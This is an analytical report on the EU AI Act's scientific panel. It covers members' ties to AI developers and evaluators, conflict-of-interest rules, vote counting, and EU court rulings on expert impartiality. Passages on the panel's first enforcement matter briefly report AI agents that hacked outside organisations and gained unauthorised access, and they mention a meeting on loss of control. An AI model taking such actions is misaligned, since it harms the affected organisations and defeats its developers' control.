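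The best evidence would come from the reserve list, which includes everyone who met the criteria but didn't get a seat. The list is valid until the panel's term ends. If the Commission dismisses a member, it can appoint a replacement from the list or, where necessary, open a new call. It must aim to preserve the panel's expertise, geographical representation and gender balance. The Future of Life Institute wanted a new call every time, since the best candidate might not have applied in 2025. Reserve candidates may also become less independent while they wait, because the call's ban on jobs with providers doesn't cover the time between applying and taking a seat.

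The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish the reserve list or any data on applicants. Zenner mentions "hundreds of applicants", but not how many qualified, where they came from or what ties they had. Without naming anyone, the Commission could publish totals by nationality, gender and area of expertise, along with the share who declared an interest in an AI company. If the reserve list is full of independent specialists from France and Germany, the limit of three kept many independent experts off the panel, but if most people on the list have worked for developers, the quotas excluded few. The AI Office keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term, so it may be impossible to compile these figures after mid-2028.

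## Who was appointed and what ties they have

The Commission recruited people who can test frontier models. Most of those with well-known hands-on experience came from third-party evaluators or used to work for developers. At least seven of the 60 members have such a background. Most of the panel are academics whose links to companies, if any, are much harder to see.

### Where the members work

According to the European Commission, most members work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. By that description, no member is currently employed by an AI company. In its June announcement, the Commission also said the members have experience in industry and "technical auditing". They could have gained it in earlier jobs at companies or at independent organisations that sell services to companies.

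The Commission's web page lists only the members' names and nationalities. Their biographies and declarations of interests are in a separate PDF. The count below is based on announcements by employers and research networks, which give a main employer for 18 members, and does not use the PDF.

| Main employer | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University | Abate, Boeva, Finck, Heintz, Hernández-Orallo, Mouratidis, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi, Samwald, Stojmenova Duh | 10 |
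| University and a separate research institute or centre | Cygert, de Rijke, Del Ser, Fritz, Jin | 5 |
| Research institute | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko | 2 |
| Non-profit | Mazeika | 1 |
| Not classified by this method | Everyone else | 42 |

ELLIS, the European network of AI researchers, is the source for ten of the 18 affiliations. Others come from notices such as the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), on Haralambos Mouratidis, and the University of Ljubljana's *Assoc. Prof. Dr Emilija Stojmenova Duh appointed to the EU AI Act* (2026). Veselka Boeva's comes from *Researcher joins European Comission's AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), published by HINTS, a research programme at Sweden's Blekinge Institute of Technology.

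Seventeen of the 18 are at universities or research institutes, but that isn't a fair sample of the panel, because universities have press offices that announce appointments and a small think tank may not announce them.

The jobs that another eight members held before their appointment are well known in the field: Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage, Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton, Marius Hobbhahn, Nicolas Moës, Charlotte Stix and Hjalmar Wijk. Of these eight, only Bengio is mainly an academic. That leaves 34 members unclassified. If "most" means at least 31 members, at least 13 of those 34 must also be academics.

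The information below about these eight and Karl Tuyls is based on their public careers up to early 2026, not on their declarations, and some may have changed jobs since. A tie to a developer does not breach the rules and is not evidence that a member is biased.

### The chair and vice-chair

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The choice of chair matters for independence because the chair helps decide who works on each task. The two also speak for the panel elsewhere. Uuk reported that in November 2026 both attended a meeting of the Advisory Forum with the chair of the AI Board, the member states' body.

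Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He was previously the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that centre, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

A critic could therefore connect the panel's chair to Anthropic in two steps. The connection is weak because Tallinn helped found the centre in 2012, nine years before the investment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh now works elsewhere. The declaration form would probably not cover it unless Tallinn's money had supported Ó hÉigeartaigh's research in the five years before he applied.

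Moës is an economist who in 2025 was executive director of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. His background is more in policy than in testing models. In November 2026, The Future Society and other groups published an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully. If Moës still led it then, he was advising the AI Office while his organisation campaigned for that office to do more.

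The ban on jobs and contracts with AI providers doesn't cover a role at a campaigning non-profit, but the form does, because it asks about posts in which a candidate defended an opinion. A developer under investigation might reasonably care more about a vice-chair who campaigns for tougher enforcement than about one who once held a small consulting contract with a competitor.

### Members from third-party evaluators

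Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 and became its chief executive. Charlotte Stix has led Apollo's work on AI governance and, according to the University of Cambridge, is a former member of Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre. Apollo specialises in studying deceptive behaviour in models, one of the subjects in the Commission's call.

The fees that developers pay Apollo don't trigger the ban, and a chief executive who signs a contract for his company doesn't become a party to it. But he has more to lose than an ordinary employee if a client leaves, particularly if he owns part of the company, as founders usually do.

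Apollo plans to sell software that monitors AI coding agents. If the software is itself an AI system, releasing it in the EU would make Apollo a provider. Its employees would then fall under the ban in the call, and probably under Article 10(2) too.

This does not establish that Hobbhahn or Stix has broken a rule. Whether the software meets the Act's definition of an AI system depends on how it works, and the phrase "which could affect" in Article 10(2) may exempt some jobs. The AI Office may already have looked at this, but the timing made it easy to miss. Apollo announced its plans in January 2026, four months after applications closed and five months before the appointments, so a declaration that was accurate in September 2025 would have needed an update.

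Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, where he was lead author of RE-Bench, a 2024 set of tasks that compares AI agents with human experts at machine-learning research. The panel needs to do similar work when it assesses how close a model is to improving other models.

METR relies on developers for free model access and also gets a small part of its income from the AI Office, so an employee who sits on the panel advises an office that pays his employer. Neither the ban nor most of the questions on the form cover this kind of tie, because the Commission wrote them to address outside interests. It probably matters less than a tie to a developer, but an adviser is supposed to be able to tell the AI Office that it is wrong, and that is slightly harder when the Office pays his employer.

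A Michael Chen from the United States is on the panel, and METR has had a policy researcher with the same name. The name is too common to assume they are the same person without the panel member's biography, so the count of seven excludes him.

Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI and has been its chief executive. FAR.AI looks for ways to make models misbehave, including by bypassing their safeguards. It caps its income from developers, so Gleave has weaker financial ties to them than Hobbhahn does, but the two are in much the same position on access.

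All four probably had to declare free or early access to models as non-monetary research support. The form is loosely worded on salaried jobs at non-profits, but this matters little for Wijk and Gleave, because those jobs would appear in a biography anyway.

### Former staff of frontier developers

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI from 2018 until October 2024. His last role there was senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). When he left, he wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working in it. He has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI developers.

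His old job doesn't bring him under the ban, because it ended 11 months before applications closed. The form does cover jobs that recent, so he would still have to declare it, along with any large shareholding he had kept in OpenAI.

Brundage's new work gives him another kind of interest, because AVERI exists to promote more outside audits of developers, which the panel could recommend. Most people would call this an opinion rather than a conflict, and the Commission presumably wanted members with opinions. But a developer could fairly point out that Brundage, though a former industry employee, isn't obviously on its side.

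Jacob Hilton was a researcher at OpenAI until 2023 and then joined the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit from which METR later split off. In May 2024 he said publicly that he had signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when he left, because he would otherwise have lost shares he had already earned, and that OpenAI had since released him from it.

The release matters because the ban would very probably have covered such an agreement while it was in force. Any shares Hilton kept would belong in his declaration.

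Karl Tuyls spent several years as a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2024 he co-founded H, a French start-up that builds AI agents, but he left within months. Founders who leave sometimes keep shares, and the form doesn't explain how to value a stake in a private company.

These three are only the best known. At least one of the 34 unclassified members could easily have worked for a developer too, for example by spending two years at Google or Microsoft before returning to a university.

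### Academics

Most of the academics have no documented tie to a developer, but that is weak evidence that none exists. A university announces an appointment to congratulate the academic and has no reason to mention who funds her laboratory. The declarations are the proper place to look for grants, but they don't give amounts.

Five of the academics in the table split their time between a university and another institute or centre, and some of these places work closely with companies. Javier Del Ser also works for TECNALIA, a Spanish centre that does applied research for industry. Maarten de Rijke also works for the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence in the Netherlands, which brings universities together with companies and public bodies in joint laboratories.

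Working with a supermarket chain or a bank is a much weaker tie to the AI industry than working with OpenAI, but a member's personal contract with such a company could still be a problem if the company counts as a provider.

Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, co-led the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are now building on the chapter, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026). This connection is neither a job nor a grant. He presents independent expertise as a way to make European rules effective and "not just an added layer of bureaucracy".

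Samwald knows better than almost anyone what the chapter requires, but if the panel has to advise on whether the Code works, he will be judging something he helped to write. Any member who develops a benchmark that the panel then considers recommending will also be judging their own work. Scientists routinely deal with this, usually by letting someone else review the work, and the panel is big enough to do that.

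Members' ties to one another are a further complication. Five of the 60 panel members are from Ó hÉigeartaigh's centre, three of them current staff and two, Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto, former staff. Four members have links to institutes or research groups in Tübingen. People who have worked together may find it awkward to tell each other that a shared interest looks bad, and the form has no question about colleagues.

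The clusters exist because few places in Europe were studying the risks of advanced AI ten years ago. They also make the panel less dependent on industry than it might have been, since people could build a career in the subject there without joining a company.

A few members have been politicians. Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister for digital transformation until 2024, and Halldóra Mogensen sat in Iceland's parliament for the Pirate Party. Their experience could help the panel explain itself to governments, but presumably neither was appointed to test models' security.

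### Members known for warning about AI

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, is the best-known member. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made modern AI possible. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems.

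Mantas Mazeika has been a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, since 2024. According to CAIS (2026), his work includes research on catastrophic risks and on the WMDP benchmark, which measures whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make weapons. CAIS describes its mission as getting safety research into the structures that govern AI, and says the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective".

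Mazeika's employer is not neutral, given its objective, but the ban doesn't apply to Mazeika because the employer is not a provider. LawZero could become a provider if it released a system under its own name, and whether the ban applied to Bengio would then depend on his exact relationship with it.

These members make it harder to argue that industry has captured the panel, but they also give companies something to complain about. If the panel approved an alert about an OpenAI model by 31 votes, and the majority included several people who had called for a pause in training such models, OpenAI's lawyers would surely raise it. Their case would be weak if they objected only that members hold views about AI risk, since most people who understand the subject do.

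Some of the members who worry most about AI also have indirect financial links to the AI industry. LawZero's early donors included Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, so LawZero, like Apollo, METR and FAR.AI, has donors connected to early investors in Anthropic. Bengio, Gleave, Hobbhahn, Stix and Wijk have each worked for at least one of these four organisations.

It is hard to say how much this affects independence. Bengio is about as free to criticise Anthropic as anyone, since he could easily find other donors. A junior researcher at an organisation with two or three large funders is less free to do so.

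### How the ties compare with the rules

The table shows how the ban and the form's questions would apply to the ties described above. This is an interpretation based on members' public careers, and a member's actual declaration could change the answer.

| Member | Tie | Does the ban apply? | Where it belongs on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, Stix | Employer charges developers and is building software | Not because of the fees; unclear because of the software | Jobs, research support |
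| Wijk | Employer uses free model access | No | Jobs, research support |
| Gleave | Employer charges developers, up to a cap | No | Jobs, managing bodies, research support |
| Brundage | Worked at OpenAI until 2024 | No | Jobs; investments if he kept shares |
| Hilton | Worked at OpenAI until 2023 | No | Jobs; investments if he kept shares |
| Tuyls | Worked at DeepMind, then co-founded H | No, if no contract remains | Jobs; investments if he kept shares |
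| Bengio | Non-profit's donors include investors in Anthropic | No | Research support names the donors, not their investments |
| Samwald | Co-led a chapter of the Code of Practice | No | Possibly "other information" |

The ban kept current employees of developers off the panel, which was its main purpose, but it has little bearing on the ties in this table. Nearly everything else depends on the declarations and what the AI Office does with them. The ban might apply in one case, which involves a company that most people would call an independent evaluator. If it does, the reason would be a product unrelated to the panel's work on frontier models.

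### How much skill the Commission obtained

The panel covers several of the hardest subjects unusually well. Its members include people who have tested models for deception (Apollo), for the ability to do AI research (METR) and for weaknesses in their safeguards (FAR.AI). They also include academics who study evaluation, such as José Hernández-Orallo, who has spent much of his career working on how to measure machine intelligence.

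The European Commission says it held a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control. The agenda also covered recursive self-improvement and "monitorability", meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing and why. The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions that a panel of AI generalists would have struggled to write. The Commission credits those questions to the panel but does not name the members who contributed.

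No one on the panel currently works at a frontier developer. Brundage left OpenAI about 20 months before joining the panel, and Hilton about three years before. They know how OpenAI makes decisions and probably which internal tests it relied on at the time, but methods have changed a lot since then. Evaluators with current access, such as METR's staff, may have more recent knowledge, but they also depend more on developers' goodwill.

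Seven people is also a small group. They can easily fill the three roles on a task if any of them may serve, but a strict view of conflicts could rule several out. In a case about OpenAI, it could exclude Brundage and Hilton because they used to work there, and Wijk because OpenAI gives METR free access. Gleave, Hobbhahn and Stix might also have to step aside, depending on their organisations' clients. The panel would then have to rely on Tuyls, Mazeika and the academics, some of whom are excellent, in a case where experience of testing unreleased models would help most.

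The small number of members with ties also limits the harm those ties could do. Their seven votes can't pass a qualified alert or a request for a company's documents. If all seven abstained on an alert, the panel could still approve it with 31 of the other 53 votes, or about 58%. They could have real influence by persuading colleagues who know less about the subject, but other members can challenge them.

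The Commission chose people who have ties to AI developers but do not work for them, which looks like a reasonable compromise overall. Appointing only academics without company money would have avoided visible ties, but it would have excluded most of the people who have tested unreleased models. Developers' own staff would have brought more current knowledge, but the Act rules them out. Whether the panel is independent enough depends on which developers its members are allowed to advise about.

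### Reactions to the appointments

There has been little published reaction to the list, and most of it comes from employers welcoming the appointment of their staff. ELLIS pointed out that its researchers make up about a sixth of the panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* largely repeated the Commission's announcement. Neither detailed criticism of individual members nor careful defence of the selection seems to have attracted much attention.

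This is surprising, given how much people argued about the panel before it existed. Zenner had wanted evaluators and younger researchers who work on frontier AI, and had feared another group of generalists. The panel includes people from Apollo, METR and FAR.AI, which largely meets his request. ICCL, which had wanted to exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, would have more reason to object if any of the declarations reveals one.

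The lack of criticism may only mean that few people have read the declarations. The United Nations' AI panel has faced more criticism. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

That report concerned a different panel, but a journalist could ask the same question about the EU panel, because several of its best evaluators have worked for organisations with donors of this kind. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it could show that it had noticed these links before the appointments and decided how to handle them. So far it has published the members' names and declarations, but not its reasoning.

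## Handling conflicts during the panel's work, and what EU courts require

A member with a tie to one developer can still give useful advice about others, so a lot depends on how the Commission assigns work and who stays out of which discussions. The implementing regulation contains fairly little on this, but EU judges have addressed it in much more detail in disputes over medicines that the Commission refused to authorise after experts advised against them.

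### One task from start to finish

When the AI Office wants advice, for example on whether a developer's new model should be classified as posing systemic risk, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur and two contributors after consulting the panel's chair. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation, it considers members' expertise, availability and "possible conflicts of interest and security concerns". It must consult members before appointing them, and members can volunteer.

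A conflict of interest is therefore one factor to weigh, and Article 7 doesn't stop the Commission from choosing someone who has one. The Commission will be most tempted to do so on subjects that few members understand. Letting members volunteer is sensible, but the member keenest to advise on a company may be motivated by past ties to it.

The regulation is inconsistent about who makes the choice. Article 7 names the Commission, recital 6 names the chair and the secretariat, and Article 15 names the secretariat alone. This makes little difference to the Commission, because the secretariat is part of it. It matters more to the chair, who has a say under the binding text but no veto.

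The secretariat must also "identify and manage potential conflicts of interests" during the panel's work. Its obvious source of information is the members' declarations, but the regulation doesn't require a new declaration for each task. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has stricter rules. A law quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024) requires EMA experts to declare at each meeting any specific interest in the agenda items. The public can see these declarations. Repeating the declaration at each meeting can catch an interest that seemed irrelevant when the expert filled in the general form. The panel could add the same step through its rules of procedure.

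Once the Commission has chosen the three, they may need the developer's internal documents. To get them, the rapporteur has to win the support of a third of the panel and show the AI Office that the three can't do the task without the documents and aren't asking for more than they need. The Office has two weeks to decide. It reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests and how it handled them, so member states can see if it keeps refusing.

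The rapporteur signs a declaration before seeing the documents, but it doesn't have to mention ties to the developer or its competitors. The two contributors don't have to sign one, although all panel members signed a general confidentiality declaration before starting work.

The three can also learn from the developer at a hearing. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one with companies and other interested groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A developer's engineers can explain their tests at the hearing without anyone from the company joining the panel.

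The regulation expressly requires reassigning a member's task to protect her independence in only one situation. If the Commission appoints her to evaluate a model on its behalf, it must check whether the appointment would compromise a task she already has and, if so, give that task to someone else. For more ordinary problems, such as owning shares in a competitor, the secretariat must rely on its general duty to manage conflicts and on the restrictions the 2025 call allows.

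### Why a tie matters more among three people

Each member has less than 2% of the votes on the full panel but makes up a third of a three-person team. The other 57 members can't see the confidential documents, so they can't check whether the team's summary leaves anything out. A rapporteur could protect a developer without lying, by describing a failed safeguard as an isolated fault. Most of her colleagues would have no way of knowing that it had failed before.

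At least seven members have worked for third-party evaluators or frontier developers. If the Commission drew three names at random, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 32%. The chance is probably much higher for tasks about frontier models, because the Commission chooses people for their expertise and these seven have a lot of it.

The Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who draft a qualified alert on their own initiative receive travel costs but no pay. A serious alert could take weeks to prepare, so the job is likely to fall to people whose employers let them do it during working hours, and some of those employers may have an interest in the result.

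The AI Office therefore pays panel members to answer its questions but not to prepare warnings it didn't ask for. This probably won't stop members from raising an urgent danger, but it could easily discourage them from slowly building a case about a less obvious one.

### Counting votes when members step aside

The regulation requires "at least a simple majority of the members" for a qualified alert (31 of 60) and at least a third for a document request (20). It doesn't say whether members the secretariat has excluded from a vote still count towards the total. The table shows the effect as percentages of the members who can still vote.

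| Members recused | Members left | Votes for an alert if all 60 count | Votes for an alert if only those left count | Votes for a document request if all 60 count | Votes for a document request if only those left count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 31 (52%) | 31 | 20 (33%) | 20 |
| 7 | 53 | 31 (58%) | 27 | 20 (38%) | 18 |
| 15 | 45 | 31 (69%) | 23 | 20 (44%) | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | Impossible | 16 | 20 (67%) | 10 |

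With 15 of the 60 members recused, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 45 votes if the majority were calculated from all 60 members, but only 23 if it were calculated from those 45. Fifteen recusals is a lot, but a strict approach might lead to that many in a case about a company like Google, which funds a great deal of academic research.

Keeping the base at 60 also means that recusal from the vote protects a developer from members biased against it, but doesn't protect the public from members biased in the developer's favour. Suppose the panel is voting on an alert about a developer. Anna owns shares in that developer, and Boris owns shares in its closest competitor. Anna would probably have voted no or abstained, so excluding her doesn't change the number of votes in favour. Boris might well have voted yes, so excluding him takes a vote away from the alert. Excluding Anna from the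 discussion is still worthwhile, because she could have talked other members out of voting yes.

The wording favours a base of 60. Someone who sits out one vote is still a member, and "at least" suggests that the panel can require more than a majority but not less. A reasonable argument against a fixed base is that every recusal then has the same effect as a vote against the alert, which gives the panel a reason to be lax about conflicts.

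The panel's rules of procedure have to cover voting, so they could exclude recused members from the count. But the rules rank below the regulation, so if the panel then approved an alert by 23 votes to 22, the provider could argue that the alert was invalid. The panel can avoid this risk by getting 31 votes every time.

The rules must also cover the "silence procedure", in which members approve a proposal by not objecting before a deadline. A recused member who correctly stays silent would seem to approve the proposal unless the rules exclude her from the procedure.

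No published rules settle these questions. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules of procedure "without undue delay", but the European Commission's page about the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, doesn't mention any. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November. The panel can adopt rules only if the secretariat proposes and agrees to them, so the AI Office can block any rule, including a stricter one on conflicts.

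### The first test

The panel's first known contribution to an enforcement matter concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen said the same day that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

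Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of the article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the investigation covered OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent the companies requests for information because it had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient.

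The European Commission says the panel has contributed questions to the Office's requests since the special meeting. If it means the requests that Euronews described, members had at most five days to suggest questions, and the secretariat had no longer than that to check which of them had ties to either company. There may also have been a later round of requests, because Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, whereas the Commission's November account emphasises containment breaches and what the companies changed afterwards.

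On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office updated members on its first enforcement actions, and members could propose topics for future work.

The Commission has not disclosed any recusals, and neither its account of the November meeting nor its page about the panel mentions one. The regulation doesn't require anyone to publish recusals, so some members may have stood aside without the public being told. But several members have worked for OpenAI or for organisations with ties to one of the two companies, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether they took part.

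Letting such members help with questions carries fairly little risk, since the companies still have to answer them and the AI Office decides what to do with the answers. The update on enforcement is a bit riskier, because if it went beyond what was in the news, members with a stake in one of the companies could have learned something useful to that company or its rival.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though the decision may slip into January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A company prepared to contest the Act's scope would also look for procedural mistakes.

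### Impartiality without proof of bias

EU law has its own standard of impartiality, which applies whatever the panel's rules say. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies the right to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially. A body can breach this right because someone in it is actually biased, which is very hard to prove. It can also breach the requirement of objective impartiality by failing to offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. A company can win a case on this ground without showing that anyone behaved badly.

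In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this requirement in a case about Linoladiol N, August Wolff's medicine for menopausal symptoms. According to Oppenhoff (2019), the winning side's law firm, the Court annulled a Commission decision that severely restricted the medicine's authorisation, because EMA's committee could not guarantee that its main rapporteur was impartial. The Commission later argued that this reasoning covered only experts with a leading role.

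### D & A Pharma: experts with ties to rivals

The French company D & A Pharma wanted to sell Hopveus, a medicine for alcohol dependence. EMA's committee on human medicines gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and the company asked for a re-examination. The committee consulted a group of outside experts and reached the same conclusion. In July 2020 the Commission refused to authorise the medicine.

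The company objected to two of the experts. Expert A was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck and Janssen. Expert B was the principal investigator in a clinical trial of AD 04, another medicine for alcohol dependence, which Adial was developing. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, found no conflict of interest. In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected almost every point of the General Court's reasoning.

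| General Court | Court of Justice |
|---|---|
| The company had no evidence of bias, such as a statement by either expert | It didn't need any, and it couldn't have obtained any because the discussions were confidential |
| The group reached its conclusions collectively | This doesn't cancel out the influence that one member may have had on the others |
| Neither expert led the group | Ordinary members can have considerable influence too |
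| AD 04 and Hopveus were not rivals, because one was for people who wanted to drink less and the other for people who wanted to stop | The same patient might switch between them, so the General Court should have considered all the relevant factors |
| EMA's policy on competing interests allowed both experts to take part | EMA has to apply its policy in a way that respects the Charter |

The Court of Justice accepted that EMA needs the best possible scientific advice and has broad discretion over how to get it. But it held that EMA can't justify weak restrictions by saying it wants as many experts as possible. The General Court had also read the policy as letting a principal investigator discuss even her own product, provided she stayed out of the final deliberations and the vote. The Court of Justice rejected that arrangement for a rival's product. The sponsor of the expert's trial could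 gain a lot commercially if the Commission refused a competing medicine, so her presence in the discussion was enough to raise a legitimate doubt.

The Court set aside the General Court's judgment over the conflict of interest. It then decided the case itself and annulled the refusal on an unrelated ground. EMA's own guidelines had required the committee to consult its standing group on psychiatry, but the committee had convened an ad hoc group instead. The Court did not finally decide whether the two medicines were rivals, although a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union says that a member of the group had a conflict. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Hopveus*, the Commission sent the agency's 2020 opinion back to it after the judgment.

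The case is therefore not an example of a court annulling a decision because of an expert's tie. But the Court held that a conflict of interest in the expert group "substantially vitiates the procedure", so there is little doubt that it would annul a decision if it had to rule on such a conflict. The Commission seems to have drawn the same conclusion, judging by its handling of another medicine.

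### Pharma Mar: when is a hospital a drug company?

In 2018 the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a bone marrow cancer treatment, because it considered that the Spanish company Pharma Mar had not sufficiently shown the medicine to be safe and effective. EMA's committee had consulted an oncology group that included two professors from the same university institute. One chaired the group's meeting, and the other had declared work on rival products.

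EMA's policy generally bars current employees of pharmaceutical companies. The university hospital linked to the two professors controlled a cell therapy centre that met EMA's definition of such a company. The General Court decided that the whole hospital therefore counted as a pharmaceutical company and annulled the refusal in 2020. Germany and Estonia appealed, but the Commission and EMA did not.

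The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023* (2023) reversed this. Under EMA's policy, universities and other research organisations are not pharmaceutical companies, and the Court held that this exclusion covers university hospitals. It reasoned that these hospitals exist for care, teaching and research, and don't market medicines.

Staffing figures helped the case against treating everyone at a university hospital as an industry employee. Estonia pointed out that four of the 4,656 workers at its only university hospital made medicines. At the Charité in Berlin, Germany's largest university hospital, the figure was at most 100 out of 20,900. Excluding all of them could have left EMA short of specialists, particularly on rare diseases, because universities and their hospitals supply the most important part of its expert network. The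 Court still barred people who work for the commercial unit itself or collaborate with it.

It then sent the case back to the General Court without ruling on the second professor's work on rival products. That work proved to be the issue that mattered when the Commission re-examined the file after D & A Pharma and withdrew its own refusal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 28.6.2024* (2024) says that an expert involved in developing a rival product had taken part, "in accordance with the Agency rules applicable at the time". The Commission asked EMA to resume the assessment from the point where the irregularity occurred. The General Court closed the case because there was nothing left to decide and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to European Biotechnology's *EC ordered to pay cost of PharmaMar vs EMA case*.

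The refusal was therefore reversed almost six years later because of one expert's tie, even though the expert had followed the rules and nobody had proved bias.

### How far the reasoning applies to the panel

A defence by the Commission that the panel only advises would look weak after D & A Pharma. The experts in that case advised EMA's committee, whose opinion then went to the Commission, and the Court still held that their view had a "potentially decisive influence" on the outcome. The scientific panel is closer to the decision than those experts were, because it advises the AI Office directly and the Office is part of the Commission.

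The Court gave little weight to the fact that a group decides together, which also weakens the argument that one member among 60 can't matter. A judge might still accept that a silent member has less influence in a group of 60 than in a group of a dozen, but the Commission couldn't argue that one member of a three-person team doesn't matter.

The rival-product reasoning fits AI rather well. The Court asked whether doctors and patients might treat one medicine as a substitute for another. Many people switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini far more easily than patients change treatments. Because only a few companies develop frontier models, a penalty for one could help each of the others. A current stake in Anthropic is therefore a problem for an expert who advises on OpenAI, even if she has no tie to OpenAI.

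The biggest difference from EMA is that the Commission often doesn't need the panel. The Commission must have an EMA opinion before it authorises or refuses a medicine under the EU procedure, but the AI Office can open an investigation, request documents and propose a fine without consulting the panel. If the AI Office does its own technical analysis, it can argue that a panel member's conflict of interest made no difference to the outcome.

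That argument mostly no longer applies after a qualified alert. If the Office acts on one, the panel's advice on the measures is a formal part of the procedure, as expert advice was at EMA. Because that advice comes from only three people, their appointments need the most careful screening.

The medicines cases give much less guidance on past ties. Both experts in D & A Pharma had current roles with drug companies. EMA's policy counts some interests for three years after they end and others for longer, but the Court didn't have to decide how long a former job should count. A panel member who left an AI developer two years ago and kept no shares is in a much better position than Expert B was.

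Pharma Mar should reassure academics whose universities have released an AI system, but it doesn't settle their case. The Court relied heavily on an explicit exclusion for universities in EMA's policy, and the AI Act's definition of a provider has no such exclusion. The same practical objection still applies, since it makes little sense to treat a law professor as an industry employee because a few colleagues elsewhere in the university released a translation tool. A court could rely on the phrase "which could affect" in Article 10(2) to keep the professor outside the ban, though the people who built the tool would probably still fall under it.

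EMA's policy treats clinical research organisations and consultancies that provide services to drug companies as pharmaceutical companies themselves, so their staff face the same general bar as drug company employees. Under a similar rule, an evaluator that developers pay to test their models would probably count as part of the AI industry, and its employees could not sit on the panel. No court would impose EMA's policy on the AI Office, but a provider could use it as evidence that another EU body considers such ties serious.

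### Could a provider use a member's tie to overturn a decision?

A provider could probably challenge a panel member's industry tie in court if the tie was current and involved a competitor, and the member had a real role in the case. The provider would normally have to wait for a decision that affects its legal position, such as a fine, because an alert from the panel is only a warning to the AI Office. Its lawyers could start by checking members' declarations, which are public.

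In the table's hypothetical case, the Commission has fined a developer after an alert from the panel. No court has yet ruled on the panel, so the assessments are an interpretation of the medicines cases.

| Panel member's tie and role | How useful it would be to the fined developer |
|---|---|
| Owns shares in a competitor and was one of the three advisers on the measures | Very useful |
| Owns shares in a competitor and joined the discussion and vote on the alert | Fairly useful, though the Commission would reply that it then investigated for itself |
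| Works for an evaluator that a competitor pays, and was one of the three advisers | Possibly useful, depending on how much the evaluator relies on that client |
| Left a competitor two years ago with no shares | Not very useful |
| Works at a university that has released an AI system, but not on the system | Not very useful |
| Has campaigned for tougher enforcement of the Act | Uncertain, because the medicines cases concern commercial interests, not opinions |
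| Owns shares in a competitor but stayed out of the discussion and the vote | Hardly useful at all |

The Commission can't defend itself just by showing that the member complied with Article 10(2). The expert in the Aplidin case had complied with EMA's rules, and the Commission still withdrew its decision. A rapporteur who owns a large stake in a competitor might break no specific rule and still give the fined developer a good argument.

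Recusal therefore protects the Commission as much as it restricts the member. The safest course is for a member with a strong current tie to leave before the discussion starts. The secretariat should also record who left and when, because the Commission may need to show a court several years later that it offered sufficient guarantees. Publishing that record would be a very small burden.

Winning such a case wouldn't clear the developer, because the Commission could repeat the procedure with different experts and might well reach the same conclusion. But the delay could still help the developer a great deal. If it lasted as long as in the Aplidin case, the model would be obsolete by the time the Commission decided again.

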